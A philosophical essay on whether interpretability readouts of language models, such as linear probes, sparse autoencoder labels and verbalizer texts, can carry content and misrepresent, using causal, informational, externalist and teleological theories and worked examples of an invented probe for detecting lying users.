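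The color scale can also change what the index indicates. Suppose two regions of one image have gradients of 0.2 and 0.1, and the same regions of another have gradients of 0.002 and 0.001. If the software divides each gradient by the largest one in its image, both maps will show values of 1 and 0.5. Bright red then indicates the strongest effect within each image, even if that effect is tiny. A reader who takes red to mean "strong" will misread the second map, and a legend that labels red "strong" will be false.

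The label on a sparse autoencoder feature is easier to separate from the rest of the readout. Suppose a dashboard shows that unit 512, labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", has a value of 4.2 at some token. The value is an index because it depends on the target model's activation there. If the dashboard shows the value as a bar, the bar's length is an icon of the unit's strength. The label is a symbol. In a similar example from Peirce, someone asks whose statue they are looking at and is told, "That is Farragut." "That" picks out the statue, and "Farragut" identifies the person it depicts. On the dashboard, the unit number picks out the feature, and the label describes what the feature responds to. If unit 512 responds equally to every suspension bridge, the label is wrong, but the value is still 4.2.

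### A camera that fills in detail

The photographs in this debate get their detail from the scene. A camera could also add detail with software that sharpens blurry pictures using what it learned from millions of others. Such a camera might photograph a car whose number plate includes a 7, from so far away that a 7 and a 1 make identical blurs on the sensor. If sevens were four times as common as ones in the training pictures, the software would turn every such blur into a crisp 7.

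We can find out which parts of the picture are traces by considering how it would differ if the scene had been different. If the car had been further to the left, the 7 would have appeared further to the left, so its position is a trace. If the plate had shown an 8, the blur would have been different, and the software would have produced a different digit. But if the plate had shown a 1, the picture would have been exactly the same. The crisp 7 is therefore a trace of the plate showing either a 7 or a 1, not specifically a 7.

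Every pixel of the digit depends on both light from the plate and the training pictures, so nobody can separate the traces from the additions by drawing a line around part of the picture. The distinction depends on which fact about the plate a viewer wants to learn.

The crisp 7 may still be fairly reliable. If sevens are four times as common as ones on local cars too, it will be right 80 percent of the time. In a town where the two digits are equally common, it will be right only half the time. In either place, a person who already has the blur learns nothing more about the plate from the sharpened picture:

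P(the plate shows 7 | blur and crisp 7) = P(the plate shows 7 | blur)

The blur would at least have shown the viewer that the digit was uncertain.

Abell describes a similar case in drawing, where an artist in front of a mountain can use a standard formula for mountains, so that the drawing's features need not depend on that mountain's. The camera's 7 depends partly on such a formula, which the software learned from other pictures. To someone who knows how the software works, the 7 may be evidence of which digits were common in training. Peirce makes a related point about a yardstick, which he calls an index because it is connected, through mechanical comparison, with the standard yard in London. A measuring device can carry traces of what its makers compared it with as well as of what it measures.

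The camera also doesn't fit Scruton's contrast between photographs and paintings. He says that photographers who break the causal link with their subject by imposing their own intentions become painters. The software weakens that link, but no one's thought replaces it, because nobody had any view about this plate. If the plate shows a 1, people will still say that the picture is wrong. They must be judging it by what the camera is for or what somebody uses the picture to show, since it doesn't express a false thought of the photographer's.

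Any readout from a trained model depends on that model's training as well as on the activation. The invented probe gives (2, 1) and (5, 4) the same score, just as the camera gives a 1 and a 7 the same picture, and the probe's training determined which differences would not affect the score. Comparing readouts helps to isolate the trace, because a probe's weights stay the same from one activation to the next, so different scores must come from different activations. The same is true of a verbalizer that doesn't choose words at random.

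The verbalizer's false phrase "Wearing my white jacket" may be like the crisp 7. The activation might have reflected something about clothing, and the verbalizer might have added the jacket and its color from patterns it learned in training. To test whether the color came from the activation, researchers could compare the verbalizer's texts for passages about a white jacket, a black jacket and a jacket of no stated color. If it wrote "white jacket" for all three, the word "white" would not be a trace of the color, though the text might still be a trace of the jacket.

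## Causal accounts of content

A verbalizer's phrase "white jacket" is a trace of a white jacket only if the text would have been different without the jacket. Some philosophers have tried to explain content by connections of this kind, proposing that a state can be about something just because the two are causally connected in the right way, even if nobody intends the state to represent anything. If they are right, a readout could be about an activation, and perhaps false of it, before anyone gave the readout a function or a use.

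Causal accounts of content are mostly theories of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes them as attempts to explain how thoughts can be about dogs without relying on anything that already has meaning, such as a speaker's intentions. But philosophers have often tested them on tree rings, thermometers and photographs, which are more like interpretability readouts than thoughts are.

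### Which twin is in the photograph

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe did much to start current interest in causal theories. Suppose Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, and a bad one may not look much like either of them. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it. Fodor (1984) makes the same point about tigers in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. However similar two tigers are, if one of them left a set of prints, the other didn't.

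A causal account works well for one part of what a readout might represent, namely which activation it is about. Suppose two prompts happen to produce the same activation, (2, 1), so the invented probe gives both a score of 0.82. The number fits both, but a particular 0.82 in the log belongs to the activation that caused it, the one the software fed to the probe on that occasion.

It is harder to use causation to explain what the score represents about that activation. The simplest theory is that a state is true if whatever caused it actually happened. But only things that happened can cause anything, so, as Fodor points out, this theory seems to make every state true.

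Stampe explained misrepresentation by appealing to normal conditions. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so its rings represent its age, and after a drought they can misrepresent it. Fodor objects that insects boring into the tree can also produce rings. Under normal conditions the rings would have represented the tree's age, but it doesn't follow that they now misrepresent its age rather than represent what the insects did.

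Fodor thinks people can separate normal from abnormal conditions only when they know what something is for. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero when there is a voltage. The reading is wrong because the device is for measuring voltage, not for detecting either low voltage or corrosion. The diameter of a coin in Fodor's pocket depends on both the air temperature and his body temperature, and he sees no reason to say that it represents one of them while the other is a background condition. A probe considered only as arithmetic is like the coin, because it has no purpose that would settle which of the things affecting its output it represents.

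### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from information instead of causes. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when two things are true:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the thing the signal is about and F is a property it might have. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog post on the book, explains that k accounts for how what someone already knows affects what they can learn from a signal. Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of two prompts contains a lie. For this engineer, a signal that guarantees that the first prompt contains no lie also carries the information that the second does. Because the probability must be below 1 without the signal, a signal cannot inform people of what they already know.

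Dretske made the definition strict because he wanted to use it to explain knowledge. In *Knowledge and the flow of information*, a summary of his book of the same title, Dretske (1983) describes knowledge as belief that information produces. If a signal could carry the information that a prompt contains a lie when the prompt contains none, the resulting belief could be false, and a false belief isn't knowledge. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, calls requiring a probability of 1 a mistake, though not one that ruins the project.

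The probability also can't be the result of coincidence. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* discusses Dretske's example of a man named Herman whose children all happen to have measles. Being one of Herman's children doesn't carry the information that a child has measles, even though all of them have it. Similarly, a probe might make no errors on a test set only because of which prompts were chosen.

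### One probe and 1,000 prompts

Suppose a company wants to detect when users lie to its language model. Researchers train a probe on the model's activations and say that it "fires" when its score is above 0.5. They then test it on 1,000 new prompts. In 100 deceptive prompts, the user lies to the model, perhaps by pretending to be a nurse. In another 100, the user openly asks the model to role-play. The remaining 800 are ordinary requests.

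| Kind of prompt | Number | Probe fires | Probe doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Role-play | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Suppose also that these counts reflect stable regularities. The probe fires 180 times, and 90 of those prompts are deceptive:

P(deceptive | fires) = 90/180 = 0.5

P(deceptive) = 100/1,000 = 0.1

On Dretske's definition, the probe's firing never carries the information that the prompt is deceptive, even on the 90 occasions when it is. The firing does carry the information that the prompt is either deceptive or role-play, because it raises the probability of that from 0.2 (200/1,000) to 1. When the probe doesn't fire, the prompt is very likely honest, but 10 of those 820 prompts are deceptive, so the absence of firing doesn't carry the information that the prompt is not deceptive.

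The result changes for someone who knows more. Suppose an engineer knows that a prompt isn't role-play because it comes from a service that blocks role-play. Of the 900 prompts that aren't role-play, 100 are deceptive, so the probability of deception starts at about 0.11. All 90 firings in that group are on deceptive prompts, so the probability of deception given a firing is 1. For this engineer, the firing carries the information that the user is lying.

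On a probabilistic account such as Scarantino and Piccinini's, a firing carries some information about deception for everyone, because it raises the probability of deception from 0.1 to 0.5. Isaac (2018) proposes representing a signal's whole content as a list of logarithms of probability ratios. If each ratio divides the probability of a kind of prompt given the firing by its probability beforehand, the entries for deception and role-play are both log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.32. The entry for ordinary requests is minus infinity, since a firing rules them out. The list records how much the firing reveals, but it treats deception and role-play alike.

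### The disjunction problem

The company would call the 90 firings on role-play false positives. They are false if a firing means "this prompt is deceptive", but all 180 firings are true if it means "this prompt is deceptive or role-play". The causal facts favor the second reading because it covers every firing, whereas deception accounts for only half. Fodor raised this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, for causal theories in general. Whenever something unexpected causes a state, a theorist can remove the apparent error by adding that cause to the state's content.

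Dretske argued in 1981 that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things cause it. If something else causes the state later, it keeps its old content and is false. Fodor objects that no definite moment separates learning a symbol from using it once it is learned. This is a reasonable objection about children, but a probe's training ends at a definite moment, when the engineers stop adjusting its weights.

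Fodor's main objection also applies to probes. Suppose a probe was trained on deceptive prompts and ordinary requests but no role-play, and it now fires on role-play prompts too. Its weights have not changed since training ended, so it would have fired on a role-play prompt then. Training therefore connected the probe's firing with prompts that are either deceptive or role-play, though no training example showed this.

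Dretske might reply that the researchers would have labeled a role-play prompt "not deceptive", and training would then have adjusted the weights to reduce the response to it. Fodor considers a reply of this kind and rejects it because it lets the teacher's intentions determine the content. He wants to explain how there can be content at all, so he cannot presuppose anyone's intentions.

A theory of readouts could appeal to people's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the underived meaning that thoughts are supposed to have from the derived meaning that people give things like the percent sign by collective arrangement. A probe's score could have derived meaning. If it does, the researchers' intentions are a legitimate reason to call the probe's firings on role-play false, but causation alone does not make them false.

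### Asymmetric dependence

In work published in 1987 and 1990, Fodor tried to solve the problem without a teacher. People sometimes see a fox in poor light and think "dog". According to Fodor, foxes cause this thought only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, whereas if people became better at recognizing foxes, dogs would go on causing it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theory, a state means *dog* if:

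1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Everything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't depend on those other causes in the same way.
3. This dependence exists at a single time, and isn't just a matter of how the connections arose.

The requirement about time excludes cases like Pavlov's dog. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean food.

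Engineers can test a probe for this kind of dependence by changing its weights. In a simplified version of the company's probe, which ignores the few prompts it misses, the probe reads one number from the activation. That number is 1 when the prompt contains something made up, whether a lie or a story, and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, the logit is 1 for deceptive and role-play prompts and −1 for ordinary requests. If an engineer sets the weight to 0, the probe stops firing on both lies and stories. Each connection depends on the other, so the dependence isn't asymmetric. The encyclopedia describes the same difficulty with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and both called jade.

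Now suppose the activation has one number for lies and another for stories, and the probe gives both a weight of 2. If we set the weight for lies to 0, the probe still fires on stories. Neither connection depends on the other, so the theory again gives no reason to say that the probe's firing means deception.

The probe's firings on role-play depend on deception historically, because the probe would not have acquired these weights without deceptive prompts in its training set. The response to the bell depends on food in the same way. Fodor excludes this kind of dependence because he counts only dependence that holds in the present.

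Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a well-placed microelectrode could presumably trigger almost any brain state, including one that represents dogs, whether or not dogs ever trigger it. Similarly, an engineer can easily make a probe fire without a prompt by entering numbers directly into its input, and this would still work if deceptive prompts never made it fire. So the requirement that every other cause depend on deception fails for practically any probe.

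The theory looks more promising if the target model makes the mistake. Suppose the model has one internal state for taking a user to be lying, and sometimes enters it by mistake when a user is telling a story. Retraining the model to recognize stories would stop the probe from firing on them without affecting its firings on lies. However, an engineer could instead stop lies from producing that state while stories continued to produce it. The probe would then still fire on stories but no longer on lies. Both kinds of firing depend on the connection between the internal state and the probe, which suggests that the firing is about a state of the target model and not about lying users.

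### The distance problem

Theories of perception face the same difficulty. A dog causes a pattern of stimulation on the retina, which causes further states in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why the resulting state means *dog* rather than the retinal pattern or any other step in the causal chain. Philosophers call this the distance or distality problem.

Whether the company's probe fires depends on at least four things. The first is the prompt's text, since editing out the lie may stop the probe from firing. The second is the activation, which comes between the text and the score and is the probe's only input. The third is the target model's belief that the user is lying, if the activation encodes such a belief. The fourth is the probe's training data, since the probe might not have fired on this prompt if the researchers had trained it on different examples.

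Dretske's definition doesn't single out one of these. A firing guarantees both that the activation lies on the positive side of the probe's boundary and that the prompt is deceptive or role-play, so it carries both pieces of information. If, on 120 of the 180 prompts, the model believed that the user was lying, a firing would make that belief about 67 percent likely, which is enough for a probabilistic account but not for Dretske. People who know how the researchers built the probe learn nothing about the training from a firing, but someone who found the score without documentation might learn something.

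Fodor explains that Dretske counts only the most specific information that a signal carries about a thing. For the activation, this might be that it lies on the positive side of the boundary, which is more specific than its having two numbers. But the rule applies only after someone has chosen the activation as that thing, rather than the prompt or the model's belief.

If the strength of the causal connection alone determined content, the probe's firing would represent the activation, which is its nearest cause and is connected to it without exception. A firing would then mean only that the activation is on the positive side of a plane, which isn't what the company built the probe to find out. It could be wrong if the software malfunctioned, but not because the prompt turned out to be role-play.

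### What interventions can rule out

Interventions on the target model provide better evidence about which causes matter. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to classify interpretability claims. The ladder separates questions about correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

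If activations at some layer predict refusals, researchers can decode refusal from that layer, but they cannot yet conclude that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusals. If researchers replace the activations and refusals become more common, they have shown that changes there affect refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Establishing what would have happened on one particular prompt is harder still, and Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

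The company could take ordinary requests and shift the model's activations in the direction that makes the probe fire. If the model then started asking users for proof of identity, the direction would have an effect one would expect from suspicion. If nothing changed across many prompts and many sizes of shift, the probe would probably not be detecting a belief that guides the model's replies.

A positive result would be consistent with several explanations. A belief that the user is lying might make the model ask for proof, but so might general caution. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot separate an equivalence class. They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. To separate the explanations here, the researchers might ask the model whether the user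 had been honest. A belief about lying should affect the answer more directly than general caution would.

Better tests can rule out more causal hypotheses, but they don't determine what the score represents. Two researchers could agree on every causal connection between the user, the activation, the target model's beliefs and the score, and still disagree about whether a firing on a role-play prompt is false. One takes the score to represent what the user is doing, while the other takes it to represent what the model believes. No further experiment would show that either is wrong, because they already agree on how every experiment would turn out.

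### Content from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that researchers who want to know what an AI system's outputs mean should look outside the system, a position they call externalism. In their main example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a bank customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. The bank shows Lucie a diagram of the network with about 150,000 connections, but it doesn't help her see why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever compare studying the diagram to examining a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable. A banknote's value depends on people's practices, and they think the content of a system's outputs likewise depends on the system's history and surroundings.

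Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names. On this theory, a speaker can refer to Richard Feynman without being able to identify him, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to Feynman. Training can play a similar part to a naming ceremony for SmartCredit's outputs. People labeled old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and the training process adjusted the network to match those labels. According to Cappelen and Dever, this process connects the outputs to the property of being high risk.

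The disjunction problem can still arise under this proposal. Suppose a programmer mislabels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output means whatever property the cases with that label share, it may mean "high risk or one of A, B and C" rather than "high risk", as the programmer intended. Cappelen and Dever find that the meaning could also depend on the formula used to penalize errors. Suppose a borrower is high risk and the network lowers the probability it assigns to this from 0.01 to 0.001. The penalty rises by less than 2 percent under the Brier score but by 50 percent under log loss, two common measures, so they can favor different properties as the best match for the same labels. Among such theories of meaning, Cappelen and Dever recommend the one that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge.

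This proposal fits a probe closely, since a probe is a small trained system whose examples people label by hand. But the company's researchers labeled prompts according to whether the user was lying, so on this theory a firing is, awkwardly, about the user rather than the target model. A truth probe trained on statements about geography would likewise be about geography. For the score to be about what the model believes, the labels would have to record the model's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

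The appeal to the interpreters' knowledge might help. Researchers who already know that the user is lying learn nothing new from the scores if they read them as being about the lie, but they could learn something by reading them as being about the model's beliefs. If the model has no such beliefs, however, the second reading produces no knowledge either, and the principle no longer favors it. The researchers would need to know a good deal about the target model before they could use the principle to decide what the probe's scores mean.

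Other readouts fit the proposal less well. A sparse autoencoder's training includes nothing like Pat's labels, because its features get names only afterwards. A verbalizer's words already have meanings in English. Cappelen and Dever mention the externalist idea that a word's meaning depends partly on how a whole community uses it. On that view, "jacket" in a verbalizer's text could mean a jacket even if nothing about a jacket in the activation caused the word.

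Cappelen and Dever also consider treating AI outputs purely as evidence, without content, which amounts to the natural-sign answer. Their example is a network that makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. They doubt that training makes such a network a reliable detector. Training guarantees only that the network responds to some structural property that most of the positive training pictures had. Small changes to a picture, some invisible to people, can make the network miss a stop sign or make the light blink when there is none, which suggests that the property can occur without a stop sign and a stop sign without the property. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a satisfactory theory of evidence and reliability would come very close to being a theory of content.

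Their warning about reliability is sound, and the role-play prompts set off the company's probe without anyone trying to fool it. The conjecture is less convincing. Researchers can report that a firing makes deception 50 percent likely and revise the figure when conditions change. If the number of role-play prompts doubled and the probe fired on 180 of them, the figure would fall to 90/270, or about 33 percent. The researchers would never have to call a firing false. However well they understood the probe's reliability, they could not determine from that alone whether a firing on role-play was an error or only weak evidence.

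Cappelen and Dever apply their view to explainable AI, the effort to build systems whose decisions come with explanations people can understand. They argue that Lucie can ask for a justification only if SmartCredit has said something, and that the reasons it gives must also have content. They note that people justify their actions to each other without knowing how their neurons are wired. They are tempted to conclude that a network's internal structure is irrelevant to explaining its decisions, and they predict that attempts to explain decisions through that structure will fail.

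This conclusion goes too far for readouts. The history of a probe's labels, or the English language, may settle what a readout means, but not whether it is true. If a dashboard shows that the model believes the user is lying, someone has to examine the model to find out whether it believes this. An externalist can reply that the model's beliefs also depend partly on its history and surroundings. But Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that a person's internal state may partly determine content, and if the same is true of a target model, researchers still have a reason to look inside it.

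## Function: how an indicator becomes able to misrepresent

One way to settle whether the company's probe is wrong when it fires on role-play is to ask what the probe is for. Dretske turned to function after his 1981 book because a signal that carries information in his strict sense can never be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he later proposed that a representation's content is what it has the function of indicating. He developed the idea in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*.

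### From indicating to representing

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains Dretske's idea with a thermostat. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, so the strip's shape indicates the temperature. A similar strip in a scrapyard would bend in the same way, but the strip in the thermostat also represents the temperature, because the designer gave it the function of indicating the temperature.

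Having a function makes error possible. When a fuel gauge sticks at "full", it no longer indicates anything about the fuel. Indicating the fuel level is still its function, though, so its reading is false once the tank empties. In the same way, a pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease has left it unable to secrete any. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, says that a mere indicator can't misrepresent because it has no job to do incorrectly.

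A device responds to many things, and its function also determines which of them it represents, as with Fodor's corroded voltmeter. Suppose a fuel gauge's needle follows a float in the tank, and the float sinks because the car is parked on a steep hill. The needle still accurately indicates the float's height, but the reading is false because the gauge's function is to show how much fuel is in the tank.

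Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, distinguishes a representation's topic, the thing it represents, from its comment, what it conveys about that thing. A fuel gauge's topic is the tank, and its comment might be "half full". A photograph of a distant black horse may show only a blurry spot, so it is a picture of the horse but doesn't represent it as a black horse. Causation can determine a readout's topic, since the invented probe's score of 0.82 is about the activation that produced it. Function is supposed to determine the comment, for example that the model treats a statement as true.

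An instrument can also fail to represent anything. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske points out that an instrument that shows 0 when the true value is 5 misrepresents that value if it is on, but represents nothing if it is off, even though it shows the same 0. Dashboards can hide this difference. If the software enters 0 for every statement that the probe hasn't processed yet, those zeros are not false readings by the probe, although a user may well take them for readings.

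### Maps, gauges and rats

*The Nature of Consciousness* explains that Dretske distinguishes three types of representational system by the source of their power to represent. Type I systems, such as maps and codes, use symbols that have no such power until people give it to them. A dispatcher might stick a blue pin in a map to stand for a van. When the van moves, the pin stays put until the dispatcher moves it.

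Type II systems, such as gauges, are natural signs that people put to use. A fuel gauge's needle would move with the fuel level whatever people thought about it, but people gave it the function of showing that level.

Type III systems have functions of their own. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe Dretske's example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, and training makes this state a cause of lever pressing. It becomes a cause because of what it indicates, so Dretske concludes that it has acquired the function of indicating the light, even though no engineer assigned it that function.

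A probe is like the gauges because its score depends on the activation, whatever anyone thinks the score is for. Nobody chose 0.82 for a particular statement the way the dispatcher chooses where to put the pin. A probe is also not much like the rat, which goes hungry if it responds to the wrong thing, because errors have no effect on the probe unless people decide to change it.

A monitor would be more like the rat if it blocked the target model's replies when the score was high and adjusted its own weights after every mistaken block. The score would then control the monitor's behavior because of what the score indicates. But engineers would still decide which blocks counted as mistakes, so the score's function would come partly from them.

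If probes are like gauges, their power to indicate is natural, but people assign them the function of indicating belief or deception in particular. Relabeling a probe's score can change which scores count as errors, but it can't make the score better evidence of belief. Dretske says of instruments in general that changing how we use or regard them changes what they represent, and may stop them from representing anything.

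Stich shows that what a sign naturally indicates can be vague. Monarch butterflies are poisonous and taste foul, and birds that have eaten one avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but aren't poisonous. Suppose viceroys are common at one end of a region, absent at the other, and gradually rarer in between. The brain state that makes a bird avoid butterflies that look like monarchs indicates "monarch" where there are no viceroys, and "monarch or viceroy" where there are many. Stich sees no principled way to say where in the region the brain state stops indicating one and starts indicating the other.

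A company whose users occasionally role-play has the same difficulty in saying whether the probe's firing indicates deception or only "deception or role-play". But it can call a firing on role-play false without deciding this, because it has given the probe the function of detecting lies, and that function doesn't change with the number of users who role-play.

### Whether training is selection

Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander explain biological functions by history, not by anyone's decision. In 1991, Neander defined a body part's function as, roughly, whatever parts of that type did for an organism's ancestors that caused natural selection to favor the genes for them. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue that applies these ideas to interpretability, explains that the heart's thumping noise is a byproduct, not a function, because it plays no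 part in explaining why animals still have hearts.

Neander's definition is for physiology and relies on genes, which probes don't have. Larry Wright had proposed a broader formula that also covers artifacts: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. If a probe runs on a server because it separates true statements from false ones, then doing so seems to be its function. But the formula also counts some effects as functions when they aren't, as Wright later conceded. For example, if a man grips a pole and an electric current from it prevents him from letting go, the formula implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. Similarly, if a probe still exists because its file crashed the program that deletes old probes, its function would be to crash that program.

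Other philosophers restrict the formula to things that exist because of selection, though not always selection among genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan allows selection among memes, units of culture that people copy from each other. Justin Garson suggested in 2011 that selection could also occur when some things last longer than others, even without copying.

A single training run fits these accounts awkwardly. Training usually adjusts one set of weights in small steps that reduce the error on the examples, so there are no rival probes to choose from. Researchers may then do something more like selection. Suppose they train a probe on each of 32 layers, keep the one that best matches the labels on new statements, delete the other 31, and copy the remaining probe to every server. That probe is there because it matched the labels best. The researchers chose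 it deliberately, so this kind of selection can't explain how representation arose in a world without any, but a theory of readouts doesn't need to explain that.

It is harder to say what the researchers selected the probe for. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a related doubt about the target model's states. The model's training data consists of texts and photos that people made, so training may have favored states that represent those texts and photos instead of the world. Similarly, the researchers did not select the probe for being right about the model's beliefs, because its labels recorded only whether statements were true.

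The probe might still have been kept because it detects beliefs. It could have matched the labels that way if the model believes most true statements and few false ones, and its activations encode those beliefs. Dretske found a similar problem in some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that draw them toward magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them.

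Whether this is misrepresentation depends on whether the magnets' function is to indicate safe sediment or magnetic north. Selection doesn't determine which, because the bacteria that reached safe sediment did so by following the magnetic field. Similarly, selection might have favored the probe for indicating true statements, the beliefs that go with them, or the activations that encode those beliefs.

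Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Its internal state would then represent that thing rather than a fixed list of clues. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually fixed. The objection is stronger for a probe, because its only clue is the activation and it stops learning when training ends.

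Millikan solves the problem by looking at the consumer of a representation, the system that responds to it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. On this account, a call is true if the response would help the monkeys survive. Running into the trees helps when there is a leopard, so the call that makes them do this means there is a leopard.

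On this view, a probe's content depends on what happens after a high score. Software might publish every statement that scores above 0.8, which is appropriate if the statement is true. Or it might schedule the model for retraining whenever a known falsehood scores above 0.8, which is appropriate if the model believes the falsehood. But Millikan's account appeals to how consumers have used a representation in the past, and a new probe has no past use. Its function could also change later, just as penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight. Some theories explain such changes by counting only recent selection.

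### One score and four functions

Stich objects that Dretske's theory doesn't settle which function the rat's brain state has. The state indicates both that the light is on and that pressing the lever will produce food, and Stich has no idea how to choose between them. By contrast, several things could settle a probe's function, and they can give different answers.

Suppose the invented probe gives 0.82 to the false statement "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds", which the target model treats as true. An aquarium shop uses the model as a chatbot and the probe to predict what the chatbot will tell customers. The chatbot won't tell them this statement, because the shop has instructed it not to discuss how animals think.

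The probe's training minimized a loss, which is a formula for penalizing errors. If the formula is log loss, a score of 0.82 costs −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20 when the label is "True" and −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.71 when it is "False". Suppose a share q of the statements that produce a certain activation have the label "True". If the probe gives all of them the score p, the average penalty is:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

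The average penalty is lowest when p = q. So if the loss determines the function, a score is supposed to match the share of "True" labels. Suppose that share is 82 percent for statements that produce the activation (2, 1). A score of 0.82 is then exactly right, even though the statement about goldfish is false. If the share were 60 percent, a score of 0.82 would misrepresent it, and the average penalty would be about 0.80, whereas a score of 0.60 would give 0.67.

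The labels suggest a different function. People labeled the training statements according to whether they were true, so a high score is supposed to indicate that a statement is true. On this view, 0.82 misrepresents the statement about goldfish. This function also conflicts with the loss when someone mistakenly labels a falsehood "True". The loss then penalizes a low score, although a detector of truth should give the falsehood a low score.

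According to the designers' documentation, the probe shows what the target model treats as true. The high score is right by that standard, because the model does treat the statement as true, but it is wrong by the standard of the shop, which wants to know what the chatbot will tell customers.

| What determines the function | What the score is supposed to indicate | Is 0.82 right here? |
|---|---|---|
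| The loss | The share of "True" labels among statements with this activation | Yes |
| The labels | Whether the statement is true | No |
| The designers' stated purpose | Whether the model treats the statement as true | Yes |
| The user's purpose | Whether the chatbot will tell customers this | No |

A probe's error rate therefore depends on what we take its function to be. The classifier by Bürger and colleagues, for example, is 94 percent accurate at sorting truths from falsehoods, the function its labels suggest. It could be more or less accurate at detecting what the model treats as true. If the model believed some of the falsehoods, a classifier that detected the model's beliefs perfectly would be scored wrong on those statements, because the labels mark them false.

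### Two teams and an accidental probe

Suppose a research team uses the probe to find which myths the model has picked up, while a publisher uses it to decide which statements to print without checking. The probe runs once on the statement about goldfish and sends both of them a score of 0.82, which is right for the research team but wrong for the publisher.

Lockery and Stich describe a thermostat that a friend has connected to his garage door, so that the door opens when the day gets warm. He might have done this to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke. The thermostat's strip bends the same way in each case, and examining it won't reveal his purpose. Similarly, neither team could discover what the other uses the score for by studying the weights. Even if the designers correctly warned the publisher that the probe is unsuitable for checking facts, the publisher's purpose would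 still make the score a mistake about goldfish.

*On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) opens with the other case, a story by the philosopher Donald Davidson in which the purposes are absent. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, reduces Davidson's body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denies that it recognizes his friends or means anything by the sounds it makes, because it has never met anyone or learned any words.

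A probe could arise in the same way. Suppose a disk error fills an empty file with the numbers 1, −1 and 0.5, which happen to be the trained probe's weights and bias. Given the activation (2, 1), the accidental probe also produces 0.82. It gives every activation the same score as the trained probe, so its scores correlate just as strongly with the model's beliefs. It is therefore as good a natural sign as the trained probe, although nobody has tested it and a researcher who found the file would have no reason to trust it yet.

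The accidental probe, however, has no function. It didn't come from training or selection, no designer gave it a purpose, and nobody uses it. If it gives 0.82 to a statement the model doesn't believe, it hasn't made an error, but the trained probe would have, if its function is to indicate belief. It is much easier to accept that the accidental probe has no function than that Davidson's replica has no thoughts, which many people resist because the replica talks and behaves as he did. If a researcher finds the accidental probe, tests it and starts using it to detect beliefs, it acquires a function, even though its weights haven't changed.

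A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* accepts that an optimization process can shape an object for some purpose, but doubts that this explains what people mean by a mistaken perception. On the commenter's view, taking a cow for a horse is mistaken only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, such as expecting to see a horse when someone turns on a light. This seems reasonable for an observer that makes predictions, but a probe score yields a prediction only when someone draws a conclusion from it. So if we apply the commenter's view to probes, the mistake is the reader's, as it is on the natural-sign answer.

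### Whether assigned content is too cheap

If people can give a probe a function just by deciding what it is for, content seems very easy to get. Anyone could fill a probe with random weights, label its scores "User is lying", and so give the scores content about lying. Scruton made a similar complaint when he said that people can use a potato to represent Lenin.

Assigning a function to a device determines what would count as an error, but doesn't make the device reliable. Suppose the random probe fires on a random half of the company's 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are deceptive. It fires on about 50 deceptive prompts and 450 others, so a prompt it fires on has about a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, the same as before anyone ran the probe. The scores have content but are useless as evidence, like the rings of a conductor who rings at random.

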